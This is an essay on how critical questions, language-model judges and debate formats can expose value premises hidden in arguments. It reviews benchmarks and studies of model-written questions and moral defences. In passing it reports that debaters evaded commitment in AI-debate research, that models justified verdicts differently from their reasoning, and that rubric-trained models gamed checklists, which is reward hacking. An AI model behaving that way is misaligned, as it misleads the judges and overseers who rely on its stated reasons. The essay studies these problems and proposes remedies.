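The passages belong to a larger dataset that Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, built from 220 passages. They took these from the 2016 US election debates, Reddit comments on those debates, the BBC programme *Moral Maze* and an online discussion of airline policies. They then collected about 22 reference questions per passage, some made from Walton's templates and the rest written by a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers gave each question one of three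 labels:

- Useful: the answer could challenge an argument in the passage.
- Unhelpful: the question is valid, but the answer is unlikely to challenge any of the arguments.
- Invalid: the question cannot challenge an argument in the passage, for example because it is too general, brings in a new concept or only tests reading comprehension.

In the last trial of the guidelines, two annotators didn't always agree on the labels. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

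To score a new question, a program measures how similar its meaning is to that of each reference question for the same passage. If the closest reference question has a similarity above 0.65, the new question gets that question's label. Otherwise, the program cannot label it. In the competition, the organizers labelled such questions by hand for each team's best entry. Each useful question earns a third of a point, so a system can earn up to one point per passage.

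Labelling the questions by hand changed the winner. The automatic scoring gave 50.0 to the entry from ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish research institute, and 61.8 to the team COGNAC. The organizers then found that ELLIS Alicante had asked 18 useful questions that were too different from the reference questions to be matched automatically, while COGNAC had asked only one such question.

This matters for hidden value premises because a question about a value most people overlook is unlikely to closely match a reference question. The public *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard* from HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country, counts every unmatched question as invalid. It now uses about 70 reference questions per passage, so fewer good questions should go unmatched. But a question about a value nobody had noticed before would still count as invalid.

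Calvo Figueras and Agerri also tested eleven models with a plain instruction and no examples. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote useful questions 56.7% of the time, averaged over three automatic scoring methods. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Did argumentation schemes help?

Three of the top four teams used argumentation schemes, as this comparison with the better of the organizers' two simple baseline systems shows:

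| Team | Language model | Use of schemes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante | GPT-4o | For half of the candidate questions | 67.6 |
| COGNAC | GPT-4o-mini | In two of three entries | 62.7 |
| StateCloud | Three open models together | None reported | 59.8 |
| DayDreamer | GPT-4o-mini | Throughout | 58.8 |
| Baseline | Gemma 2 9B | None | 52.9 |

The schemes may not explain these scores, because the three teams that used them also used GPT-4o or its smaller version, and several teams found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. The model isn't the whole explanation, since another team used GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning and scored only 52.0. COGNAC's result is also doubtful evidence for the schemes because, according to Calvo Figueras and colleagues, its best system relied on example questions from similar passages, which is a different technique from describing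 the schemes.

Two lower-ranked teams, Webis and ARG2ST, tried schemes but left them out because schemes improved their results too little. Webis found that schemes made the questions rigid and formulaic. ELLIS Alicante found that schemes made the questions better but less varied. Its system therefore wrote eight candidate questions for each passage, only half of them based on schemes, and a model chose the best three.

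The selection instructions encouraged the model to prefer questions that appeared more than once, on the theory that repetition suggests relevance. This is sensible for scoring well. But if the model usually treats a value as obvious, perhaps only one candidate in eight will question it, and a preference for repetition would tend to remove that candidate.

DayDreamer used schemes most thoroughly. Its system filled in the template of each scheme it found in a passage, then wrote questions from the completed template. It performed poorly on practical reasoning and expert opinion, and Calvo Figueras and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of the scheme descriptions matters. These two schemes are among those where value premises most often go unnoticed, so a system that works well with schemes in general may still fail to find values.

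### How many of the questions were about values?

The labels do not distinguish questions about values from questions about facts. A system earns the same third of a point for asking how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate as for asking why those jobs matter more than the extra pay. The winning score therefore does not measure how often the system found value premises.

Some of the questions do concern values. In an example from Calvo Figueras and colleagues, a speaker claims that a form of capitalism wasn't generating "sufficient surpluses". Two of the useful questions are about evidence and other explanations of where the money went. Another is about how to define and measure "sufficient surpluses". To answer it, the speaker has to decide how much is enough, which is partly a value judgment.

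HiTZ uses Hillary Clinton's argument about the minimum wage and a fairer economy to illustrate the format for entries, with three sample questions. One asks what she means by an economy that works for everyone, and another asks how she defines "good jobs". Both could lead her to state a value. The third asks how her plan to make the economy fairer would benefit the working class. It assumes that the plan would make the economy fairer, and none of the three questions asks what makes an economy fair.

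The models' most common wording also directs attention to facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often generated the question "What evidence supports the claim that…?" Half of the questions from Alibaba's two Qwen models were either requests for evidence like this one or questions about how the speaker addressed a related matter. If someone asks Clinton for evidence that the economy is unfair, she can cite correct figures on wages without explaining why that distribution of wages is unfair.

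The labels could even discourage questions about values. "What do you mean by fair?" resembles a reading-comprehension question, and those count as invalid. An annotator who thinks fairness is obviously a good reason to raise the minimum wage may judge a question about it unhelpful. Two annotators who share that view would agree, so measuring their agreement wouldn't reveal the problem.

The systems had difficulty with most of the *Moral Maze* passages. In one, the speaker defends laws that protect borrowers more than lenders, and the systems often confused which side he was on. Calvo Figueras and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the topics. The results don't show whether the moral content also made the passages harder.

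### Finding what speakers left out

A judge who wants a list of an argument's premises, including the unstated ones, needs a different kind of system. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; revised September 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about the risks of AI in episodes from 2018 to March 2026.

Models first summarized each guest's views. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then independently identified the guest's conclusions and the premises supporting them. They gave each premise one of five types and marked it as stated or unstated. On the assumption that the speaker meant the argument to be coherent, they added the unstated premises it needed. Finally, GPT-4.1 compared the two analyses with the summary and produced the final version.

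This yielded 1,943 conclusions, and the arguments for 76% of them had at least one unstated premise. The share that speakers left unstated varied a lot by type:

| Type of premise | Example | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Loneliness is a significant social problem. | 42.5% |
| Definitional | True connection requires being deeply seen and understood. | 39.7% |
| Causal | Automation displaces workers. | 32.3% |
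| Factual | Generation Z reports more loneliness than earlier generations. | 9.1% |
| Forecast | AI will make many jobs disappear. | 4.9% |

Evaluative premises are what earlier sections called value premises. Koçak and colleagues suggest that speakers leave out evaluations and definitions because they consider them self-evident or widely accepted. If so, speakers are most likely to omit the premises that a judge with different values would want to examine.

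In one case, the investor Ray Dalio argued that automation benefits people on average but creates inequality that calls for an emergency plan. The models supplied the unstated premise that a situation that harms many people requires emergency action even when the average person gains. This is a value premise, because someone who cared only about the average could accept all of Dalio's facts and see no emergency.

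This premise may not be exactly what Dalio had in mind, because an argument usually has several possible reconstructions. The models also supplied the premise that inequality threatens social stability, which might be his main concern. A judge could treat both premises as suggestions and ask him which he accepts.

The figures are uncertain because the models looked for premises in the summaries, so "unstated" means missing from a summary. If a guest mentioned a value and the summary dropped it, the premise would wrongly count as unstated. A summary might also spell out a value that the guest only hinted at, and the premise would then wrongly count as stated.

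For the human check, two doctoral students first extracted the arguments from thirty summaries themselves, then reviewed the models' versions. The researchers asked them whether they were satisfied and whether the models had made anything up or left anything out. In late 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of the 109 arguments. In June 2026, with newer output, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, and neither found anything invented. These good results support the claim that the models represented the summaries faithfully. They don't directly support the figure of 42.5%, because the researchers didn't ask the students to check the type of each premise.

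### The lonely and the dating apps

Koçak and colleagues also compared guests with opposing conclusions to find where their premises differed. On human relationships, for example, they compared Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot app Replika, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness and said that 80% of conversations with Replika make users feel better immediately. Huberman was concerned about AI personas on dating apps because he values real human interaction.

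In the researchers' view, Huberman questions whether feeling better thanks to an artificial partner is the good that Kuyda claims to measure, but he doesn't contest her measurements. If two people accepted the same figures and still disagreed in this way, more surveys of Replika users wouldn't help them. They would need to discuss what is valuable about company.

But Kuyda and Huberman spoke in separate interviews, years apart, and his remarks were about dating. He never accepted her figures, and a person could, without contradiction, recommend a chatbot to an isolated widower and object to fake profiles on a dating app. Their remarks illustrate a disagreement about values, but they are weak evidence that Kuyda and Huberman have one.

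One premise of Kuyda's own argument is that true connection requires *being* deeply seen and understood. Another, which the models supplied, is that conversational AI can make a user *feel* deeply seen and understood. Someone who thinks that being understood requires a person who understands could accept both premises, along with the 80%, and still deny that the app provides true connection. Listing the premises makes the difference between them, which is easy to miss in conversation, much easier to see.

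### Values labelled as facts

The models did less well with values already in the speaker's words. Another of Dalio's premises is that automation is beneficial on average and has a positive overall impact, which the models labelled factual. Economists can measure average income, but calling the overall impact positive requires deciding which effects are good and how to weigh them against the bad ones.

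The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI built to become intimate with people amounts to "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction". The models labelled this claim factual too. Koçak and colleagues define a factual premise as one that asserts an empirical state of affairs, and an evaluative premise as a judgment about desirability or worth. Both labels seem wrong, or at least incomplete, by those definitions.

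Harari's label also affected how the models classified his disagreement with Mark Zuckerberg. They found that Zuckerberg sees AI systems as realistic team members while Harari sees them as weapons, and they called this a factual disagreement. Koçak and colleagues comment that these are "facts of a particular kind", about what the systems are and what they are for. Counting users or hours would not settle whether "weapon" is the right word.

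Sometimes the value premise seems to be missing from the analysis. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI. Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, argued that engineers can manage the risks by improving AI systems step by step, as they did with jet engines. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men's disagreement is not about values, since both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

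But even if LeCun admitted that engineers can't guarantee safety, and Yampolskiy admitted that better engineering reduces the risk, they might still disagree about how small the risk must be before anyone builds such a system. Dr Shah needed a threshold for acceptable risk before she could call the playground safe, but neither man's list of premises includes one.

A handful of examples can't show how often the models make such mistakes, but even a low error rate would matter because factual premises are so common. In the arguments about existential risk, an average of 38.6% of the premises were labelled factual and 16.6% evaluative. If one in ten of the premises labelled factual were really a value judgment, another 3.9% or so of all premises would be evaluative, bringing the total to about 20.5%. The models would then have labelled nearly a fifth of the value premises as facts.

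The finding about unstated values therefore covers only premises that the models identified as evaluative. If a speaker words a value as a fact, the models may count it as a stated factual premise. This would make speakers seem more open about their premises than they are, since the value was hidden.

Mislabelling could also affect the study's main conclusion, that arguments about extinction and jobs depend mostly on causes and forecasts. Value judgments made up 11.1% of the basic disagreements about extinction and 6.7% of those about jobs, both less than their share of the premises. In the debate about human relationships, they made up 33.4% of all disagreements and 25.6% of the premises, but the difference was not statistically significant.

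Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method might miss values speakers don't mention. They reply that the models recover unstated premises, and that a separate project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also found that forecasts and causes mattered more than morals. Both replies are reasonable for values that speakers leave out, but the first doesn't help with values that the models label as facts. The second is stronger because experts who talk for months have time to notice each other's loaded words, though they may still overlook values they share.

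Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they classify disagreements correctly. When DeepSeek and Claude found the same disagreement, they gave it the same type 83% to 87% of the time, depending on the topic. But two models, like two debaters, can agree that a loaded description is a fact because they share the value judgment in it.

The lists of premises are therefore more useful to a judge than the comparisons between speakers. A comparison shows only where the two sides differ, so it leaves out any value premise both accept. The judge could start with the evaluative and definitional premises on each side's list, then ask of each supposedly factual premise whether people with opposed politics would still dispute it if they agreed on every measurement.

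### Do the questions make a model a better judge?

In 2024, Federico Castagna, Isabel Sassoon and Simon Parsons proposed critical-questions-of-thought, an early method for using critical questions with language models. A model drafts its reasoning, checks the draft against questions based on Toulmin's account of argument, and then gives its answer. They reported better results on reasoning and mathematics problems than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. These results are only weak evidence that a model would notice a disputable value, because it can improve on such problems by catching errors in logic or calculation, and an argument with a hidden value premise may contain no such errors.

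Models have also had trouble judging the questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave three models the annotators' guidelines and asked them to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. Their agreement with people never rose above a kappa of 0.1, which is close to chance. One of the three was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the best questions in the same study. Its kappa rose to 0.57 when it only had to match each question to one that people had already labelled and that asked for the same information.

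Even so, all the teams in the competition that added a step for selecting or ranking questions reported better results. Both findings can be true because a system that writes eight questions and keeps three needs only a slight ability to tell good questions from bad ones. Several teams found that their classifiers labelled most questions as useful. A judge with the same tendency would raise too many objections and treat too many of them as serious.

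The TriLLaMa team tried debate for this task, with two models arguing about whether a question was useful and another model deciding. This worked less well than asking a single model, because the debaters strayed from their positions and tried to evaluate all ten candidate questions at once. The result comes from one design with models from 2024, but it suggests that debate can make judgments worse when the debaters aren't kept to one point.

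None of these studies measures whether a model can detect a value judgment presented as fact. The competition measures whether questions are useful, regardless of what they are about. Koçak and colleagues come closest, but they rely on the models' own labels to identify which premises are values. Calvo Figueras and Agerri leave for future work the question of whether a model performs better when it uses critical questions as a step in its reasoning.

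Koçak and colleagues' published material would make a first test fairly easy to run. People with opposed views on AI could read a sample of the premises labelled factual and mark those they would still dispute if they agreed on every measurement. Researchers could also take premises that the models had correctly labelled evaluative and reword them as reports, so that "this would harm society" becomes "this is a weapon against society". If the label changed to factual, the rewording alone would have caused the model to miss the value judgment. The sample should also include ordinary facts, because otherwise a model that labelled everything a value judgment would get a perfect score.

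## Answers that satisfy a critical question in form only

A critical question can expose a hidden value premise only if the answer discloses it. Suppose an opponent asks the town council whether keeping rough sleepers off the benches is worth driving some of them to the riverbank, and the council replies, "Public safety matters to everyone in this town." The reply is relevant and probably true, but the judge still doesn't know how the council weighs clear benches against people sleeping by the river.

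A formal-only answer is relevant to the critical question but doesn't disclose or defend the value premise the question was meant to expose. A debater may give such an answer on purpose, or may find the value too obvious to mention. The judge usually can't tell which, so looking for signs in the answer is safer than guessing at the motive.

### How to answer without disclosing a value

Politicians often answer questions in form only. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a paper from a competition to classify answers in US presidential interviews, cites research in which politicians gave clear replies to only 39–46% of questions on television. Of the competition's nine types of answer, general answers, partial answers and deflections are closer to formal-only answers than dodging is, because a judge will probably notice when a speaker ignores the question. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*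 (2026) defines a general answer as one that lacks the requested detail, a partial answer as one that supplies only a component of what the interviewer asked for, and a deflection as one that starts on topic but then makes a different point.

The council's reply about public safety is too general because it names a value that nobody disputes without ranking it against anything. People who oppose the benches could give the same reply word for word. They also think safety matters, and some oppose the benches on safety grounds, since a riverbank is a dangerous place to sleep. The reply therefore can't explain why the two sides disagree. The judge can ask what the council is willing to give up for safety here, and whose safety it means.

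A council that wants to look more conscientious might list the side effects: "We recognize that some people may move to the riverbank, that the benches will cost £30,000 and that visitors will no longer be able to lie in the sun. Having considered all this, we recommend the benches." Someone ticking off critical questions would mark the one about side effects as answered. But the council hasn't explained how it got from the list to the recommendation. The judge can test the answer by imagining that thirty people would move to the riverbank instead of three. If the council could still give the same answer word for word, it has listed the side effects without weighing them. The judge can then ask how many people would be too many.

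The council could also answer a related factual question instead of the one it was asked. It might say, "We checked, and only eight people moved to the riverbank." This evasion is harder to recognize because the figure is relevant and took work to collect. But the opponent asked whether the benches were worth it, and the council has only reported how many people they affected. The judge can accept the figure and ask the original question again to see whether it still needs an answer.

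A fact can sometimes settle a question about values. If all eight people now have beds in the church hall, there may be no harm at the riverbank left to weigh. A judge who treated every factual reply to such a question as an evasion would be unfair to debaters who had solved the problem.

A debater can also avoid a question before anyone asks it. Suppose the council stops mentioning public safety and argues that without the new benches, complaints will double and the shops will lose customers. It has recast a value-based argument as an argument from consequences, which has its own critical questions. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposal for recording how AI systems reach their conclusions, gives a short list for arguments from bad consequences, covering how likely and how severe the harm is, whether the action produces it, and whether a less costly alternative would avoid it.

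The question about severity leaves some room for values, but a critic could work through the whole list without asking whether complaints are a good enough reason to move people on. The sign of recasting is that a value disappears between turns while the recommendation stays the same. The judge can keep asking the original scheme's questions, or ask whom the consequences would harm and why that harm should decide the matter.

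### Nine models defend their verdicts

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well language models answer critical questions about their own moral arguments. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas in which no action was clearly the best one. The procedure had four phases:

1. The model gave a verdict in its own words. The researchers separated the reasoning it produced before the verdict from the justification it presented to the reader.
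2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argumentation scheme in each text and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answered the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently scored the answers.

The scoring used three standards from the philosopher Trudy Govier. Premises should be acceptable and relevant to the conclusion, and together they should give adequate grounds for it. The judges gave each answer a bottom, middle or top mark on each standard, and the researchers converted these marks to 0, 0.5 or 1. The judges then marked the defence as a whole in a similar way. A defence failed if any answer, or the defence as a whole, received a bottom mark on any standard.

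The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of 3,389 cases, and a person settled the other 352. This is good agreement, but much of it could arise by chance. Only 18.2% of the scored defences failed, and two judges who each failed that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two thirds of the failures, and the judges disagreed on roughly 30% of the defences by those two models.

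For every model, fewer than 0.5% of single answers and of whole defences failed on relevance. This is a good result, but checking relevance doesn't help a judge find answers that satisfy a question in form only, because those answers are relevant by definition. For example, "Public safety matters to everyone in this town" would pass the check.

The marks for sufficiency are more informative. For these, the judges decided whether the whole defence had dealt adequately with the critical questions. Seven of the nine models averaged between 0.48 and 0.61, close to the middle mark, which Henselmans and colleagues say is for a defence that engages with a challenge without resolving it. A skilful answer that satisfies a question in form only would deserve that mark, but so would an honest answer to a dilemma that nobody can resolve, and the dilemmas in this study were chosen for being hard.

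Value-based practical reasoning had the longest list of critical questions of any scheme, but the models did no worse at satisfying it than the others. Henselmans and colleagues take this as a sign that their procedure treats different kinds of argument comparably. The result is less reassuring for anyone who hopes that a long list will bring out hidden values, because the marks would be the same whether the answers defended those values well or the additional questions were easy to answer without disclosing any.

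The study wasn't designed to tell these apart. The models had no opponent and nothing to gain by hiding a value, so their answers don't show what a debater would do to win. The researchers also didn't plant value premises in the arguments, which would have let them count how many the questions exposed.

The two judges, Claude and GPT-5.4, were also among the nine models tested, and Claude chose the questions. There is little sign that Claude favoured itself. It had the highest failure rate, 54.8%, and the two judges failed Claude's defences for insufficiency about equally often. GPT-5.4 had the best average score, but Claude disagreed with GPT-5.4's verdicts on only 0.5% of GPT-5.4's own defences. Llama's failure rate of 50.6% is harder to interpret, because Llama often ignored the required format and the judges sometimes had to score muddled answers.

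### Values in the reasoning, consequences in the justification

The study also provides some evidence of recasting. For eight of the models, Henselmans and colleagues could compare the scheme in the reasoning with the scheme in the justification of the same verdict:

| Scheme | Share of reasoning texts | Share of justifications | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based practical reasoning | about 72% | about 67% | −5.6 |
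| Argument from consequences | about 8% | about 16% | +7.8 |

Across 1,600 pairs of texts, that is about 90 fewer value-based arguments and 124 more arguments from consequences. Every model changed its scheme on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, though not always from values to consequences.

Henselmans and colleagues call this rhetorical recoding. They suggest that models present a judgment in whichever form is easiest to defend in a short text, and that consequences are easier to defend because they involve particular people and outcomes. This explanation is plausible but untested. Random mistakes by Claude in classifying the schemes would affect both the reasoning and the justifications, so they wouldn't easily produce a shift in one direction. But most models' justifications were much shorter than their reasoning, and a value may be harder to recognize in a short text.

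The researchers had only summaries of the reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these may not match the actual reasoning. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, so they left it out of the comparison.

If the shift is real, it matters for debate because it happened before anyone asked a critical question. A model that isn't trying to evade anything may still reason from a value and then write a justification about outcomes. A judge who reads only the justification would then choose the questions for arguments from consequences and miss some that apply to the reasoning. When the reasoning is available, the judge can check it for a value missing from the debater's public argument.

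The models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by up to about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this difference may be because a model defending its reasoning could see both texts, while a model defending its justification could see only the justification.

### Firm answers and honest admissions

Defences that scored poorly on grounds hedged more. They used words like "might", "may" and "could" about 13 times per thousand words, compared with about 9 in the rest, and more of them included an expression of doubt such as "I think" or "unclear" (27.1% against 18.7%). They were nearly as long as the highest-scoring defences, with a median of 738 words against 767.

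The judges gave only 2.1% of the scored defences the lowest mark for stability, which meant the model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument. More often, a model made a firm claim and then qualified it in response to the critical questions.

Some of these qualifications were probably evasive, but others may have been exactly what a judge needs. Suppose someone asks two debaters whether the cameras in the city's parks are worth the loss of privacy:

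- "The cameras will make the parks safer, and a city's first duty is to keep people safe. It should install them."
- "That could depend on your values. Someone who cares more about walking in a park unrecorded might reasonably reject the cameras."

The first answer is firm but never compares safety with privacy. The second reveals that the conclusion depends on a ranking. It also weakens the debater's claim and contains two of the words that were more common in low-scoring defences.

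Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring records whether a model narrowed its claim but not whether it was right to do so. Such scoring may therefore favour a firm answer over an honest admission that the conclusion depends on values, though the study did not test this. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are consistent with this possibility but do not prove it. The model had the most failures and expressed doubt in 34.8% of its defences, twice as often as the other models.

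Older evidence supports the same conclusion. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that Llama-3-70B-Instruct preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers without changing their content, the figure fell to 22.8%. More recent judges may be better at this. The added uncertainty also served no purpose, whereas a debater who admits that a conclusion depends on values gives the judge information.

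Debates also encourage debaters to stand firm, because conceding a point may lose them the debate. Henselmans and colleagues note that earlier debate researchers treated it as noise when debaters gave up a provably false position. They would like tests in which the people affected by a decision can accept or reject a concession.

Researchers could test the inference directly on a smaller scale by taking a defence that judges had already scored, adding a sentence that names the ranking its conclusion depends on, and having the same judges score it again. If the marks fell, the judges would be penalizing disclosure. They would also need to add a vague sentence of the same length to other copies, to find out whether the judges could tell an admission from a hedge.

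### What a count of answers leaves out

One way to avoid such difficulties is to just count answers. Chang and Chang propose measuring critical-question coverage as the number of critical questions answered divided by the number that apply. They multiply coverage by a score for identifying the right scheme and use the product as one measure of how well a system has evaluated an argument. They present no experimental results for it.

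Coverage gives every question the same weight. Suppose the council answers fifteen of the sixteen questions about its benches and skips the one about whether an empty square would promote public safety. Its coverage is 15/16, or about 94%, although it has avoided the question meant to reveal whose safety it has in mind. If it then adds "Yes, an empty square is a safer square," its coverage rises to 100%, but the judge still doesn't know whose safety the council means.

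The result also depends on who decides that a question has been answered. Chang and Chang acknowledge that the automatic checks on their records verify "field consistency, not field truth". A record can pass even if the system's answer is suitably worded but wrong.

They also propose a measure called value transparency, which suits hidden values much better. It is the number of value premises the arguer has declared divided by the number the argument requires. The two measures diverged widely in the debate about cameras in the city's parks. The debater answered all seven of the judge's questions, so coverage was 100%. But the argument needed four value premises, and the debater clearly stated only one, that fewer than 100 assaults a year is safe enough.

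The debater only half stated two other premises. The debater called patrols too expensive without comparing their cost with the disadvantages of cameras, and ranked safety above privacy without mentioning the 30 assaults or the visitors the cameras would record. The debater never stated the premise that quiet parks deserve the same protection as dangerous ones. Value transparency was therefore 25% if the half-stated premises don't count and 75% if they do.

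Someone first has to list the premises that the argument requires, and missing one that the debater also missed raises the debater's score. If the judge had also failed to think of the quiet parks, the list would have contained only three premises, and a lenient count would have given the debater 100%. The measure also gives credit for declaring a value, even one the debater can't defend.

In Chang and Chang's scheme, low value transparency lowers an argument's score but doesn't prevent its acceptance, whereas unsupported premises, exaggerated conclusions and two kinds of causal error each can. For questions of policy and ethics, there is a good case for letting undeclared values block an argument too, at least when the conclusion depends on them.

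Using a count of answers to train debaters would be riskier than using it to describe a debate. In both *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained against checklists for medical answers scored higher on them, but judges who saw no checklist preferred the answers the models gave before this training.

### Let the opponent ask

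In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, Claude prepared all the questions before the model answered any of them, so nobody could follow up a weak reply. In a debate, by contrast, when the council says that public safety matters to everyone, an opponent can ask, "Does that include the people who sleep in the square?" The opponent can also tailor questions to the weak points in the council's argument, which isn't possible with a standard list.

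But opponents ask questions to win. They may choose questions that make the council look foolish over ones that make its values clear, or ask so many that the council has no time for its own case. Limiting the number of questions would help, since an opponent with only three has a reason to choose them well.

A limit won't help when both debaters rely on the same value, so the judge needs to keep at least one question for a value that both seem to take for granted.

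### Hold debaters to their answers

Henselmans and colleagues mention a problem that Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 from their research on debate. Dishonest debaters avoided committing to definite positions and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their arguments. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was a form of cross-examination in which a debater could question copies of the opponent that had no contact with one another, and quote their answers to the judge.

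An example with prime numbers illustrates the problem. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). There are only four, because the debater has counted 5 twice. The argument works only while "between" is vague. Once the debater defines it, either at least one count is wrong, or both ranges include 5 and the counts can't simply be added.

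A debater can exploit a vague word for a value in a similar way. The council might claim that the benches promote public safety because rough sleepers are at risk of attack in the square. When the opponent mentions the riverbank, the council might reply that public safety concerns the people who use the square by day. Before either argument comes up, the opponent could ask a copy of the debater whether public safety includes the safety of rough sleepers. If it does, the council has to count the danger at the riverbank, and if not, the council can't claim to be protecting the people it moves on.

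Cross-examination catches a debater who uses a value inconsistently, but it is much less effective against one who always means the same thing by "safety" and never explains why safety should come first. Two copies of the debater may also give different answers because the debater had never thought about the question, which is a weakness in the argument but not a sign of dishonesty.

Making answers binding also disadvantages honest debaters, who may learn something during a debate and change their minds. Henselmans and colleagues cite Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's view that dialogue becomes pointless if an arguer keeps evading commitment or never retracts anything. A reasonable rule would let debaters openly withdraw an answer if they also give up whatever depended on it. The council could decide that public safety includes rough sleepers after all, but it would then have to reconsider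 its position on the riverbank.

Someone has to keep track of the binding answers. Chang and Chang's format could help because it keeps every entry and adds corrections as new versions linked to the old ones, so a judge could check what the council meant by "safety" at each stage. In a spoken debate with a human judge, two or three binding answers may be the most anyone can follow.

### Ask for the ranking that would reverse the conclusion

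The judge can also require each debater to complete the sentence "You should reject my conclusion if you think that … matters more than …" For the cameras, this might be "if you think that leaving every visitor unrecorded matters more than preventing about 30 assaults a year." The debater then states publicly which ranking of values would justify rejecting the conclusion, which the judge would otherwise have to work out alone by re-ranking them.

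A critical question that requires the debater to fill two gaps in a sentence is harder to satisfy in form only than an ordinary one. Naming a popular value fills only one gap. Listing side effects fills neither until the debater picks one side effect and weighs it against the benefit. A debater who argues from consequences can still put them in the sentence, but has to say what they are supposed to outweigh.

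A debater could cheat by choosing a ranking that nobody holds, such as "if you think assaults don't matter." An opponent can respond with a calculation like the earlier one for the benches, which were worth having only if the council put the harm of driving people to the riverbank at less than 18.

Suppose the council says that only someone who puts the harm at 100 should reject the benches. The opponent can point out that 20 is enough. The rule should therefore require the mildest ranking that would reverse the conclusion, and let the opponent win the point by finding a milder one. This also works without numbers. An opponent of the cameras could say, "I think assaults matter a great deal, and I would still reject cameras in the quiet parks."

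Some conclusions don't depend on how the audience ranks values. For example, Hal was justified in taking Carla's insulin, provided he compensated her, whether the audience put life or property first. A debater with such a conclusion should be allowed to answer that no reasonable ranking would reverse it. Debaters whose conclusions do depend on the ranking would be tempted to give the same answer, so the opponent needs a turn to look for a counterexample.

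Requiring the sentence mainly hurts the debater who answers well, because it gives the opponent a ready-made objection and implies that some judges should vote the other way. If only one side had to provide it, that side would be at a disadvantage, and even if both had to, the more candid debater could still lose if the judge preferred firm answers. The judge should therefore ask both sides for the sentence before the opponent's questions begin, and mark down a missing or far-fetched ranking but not an honest one.
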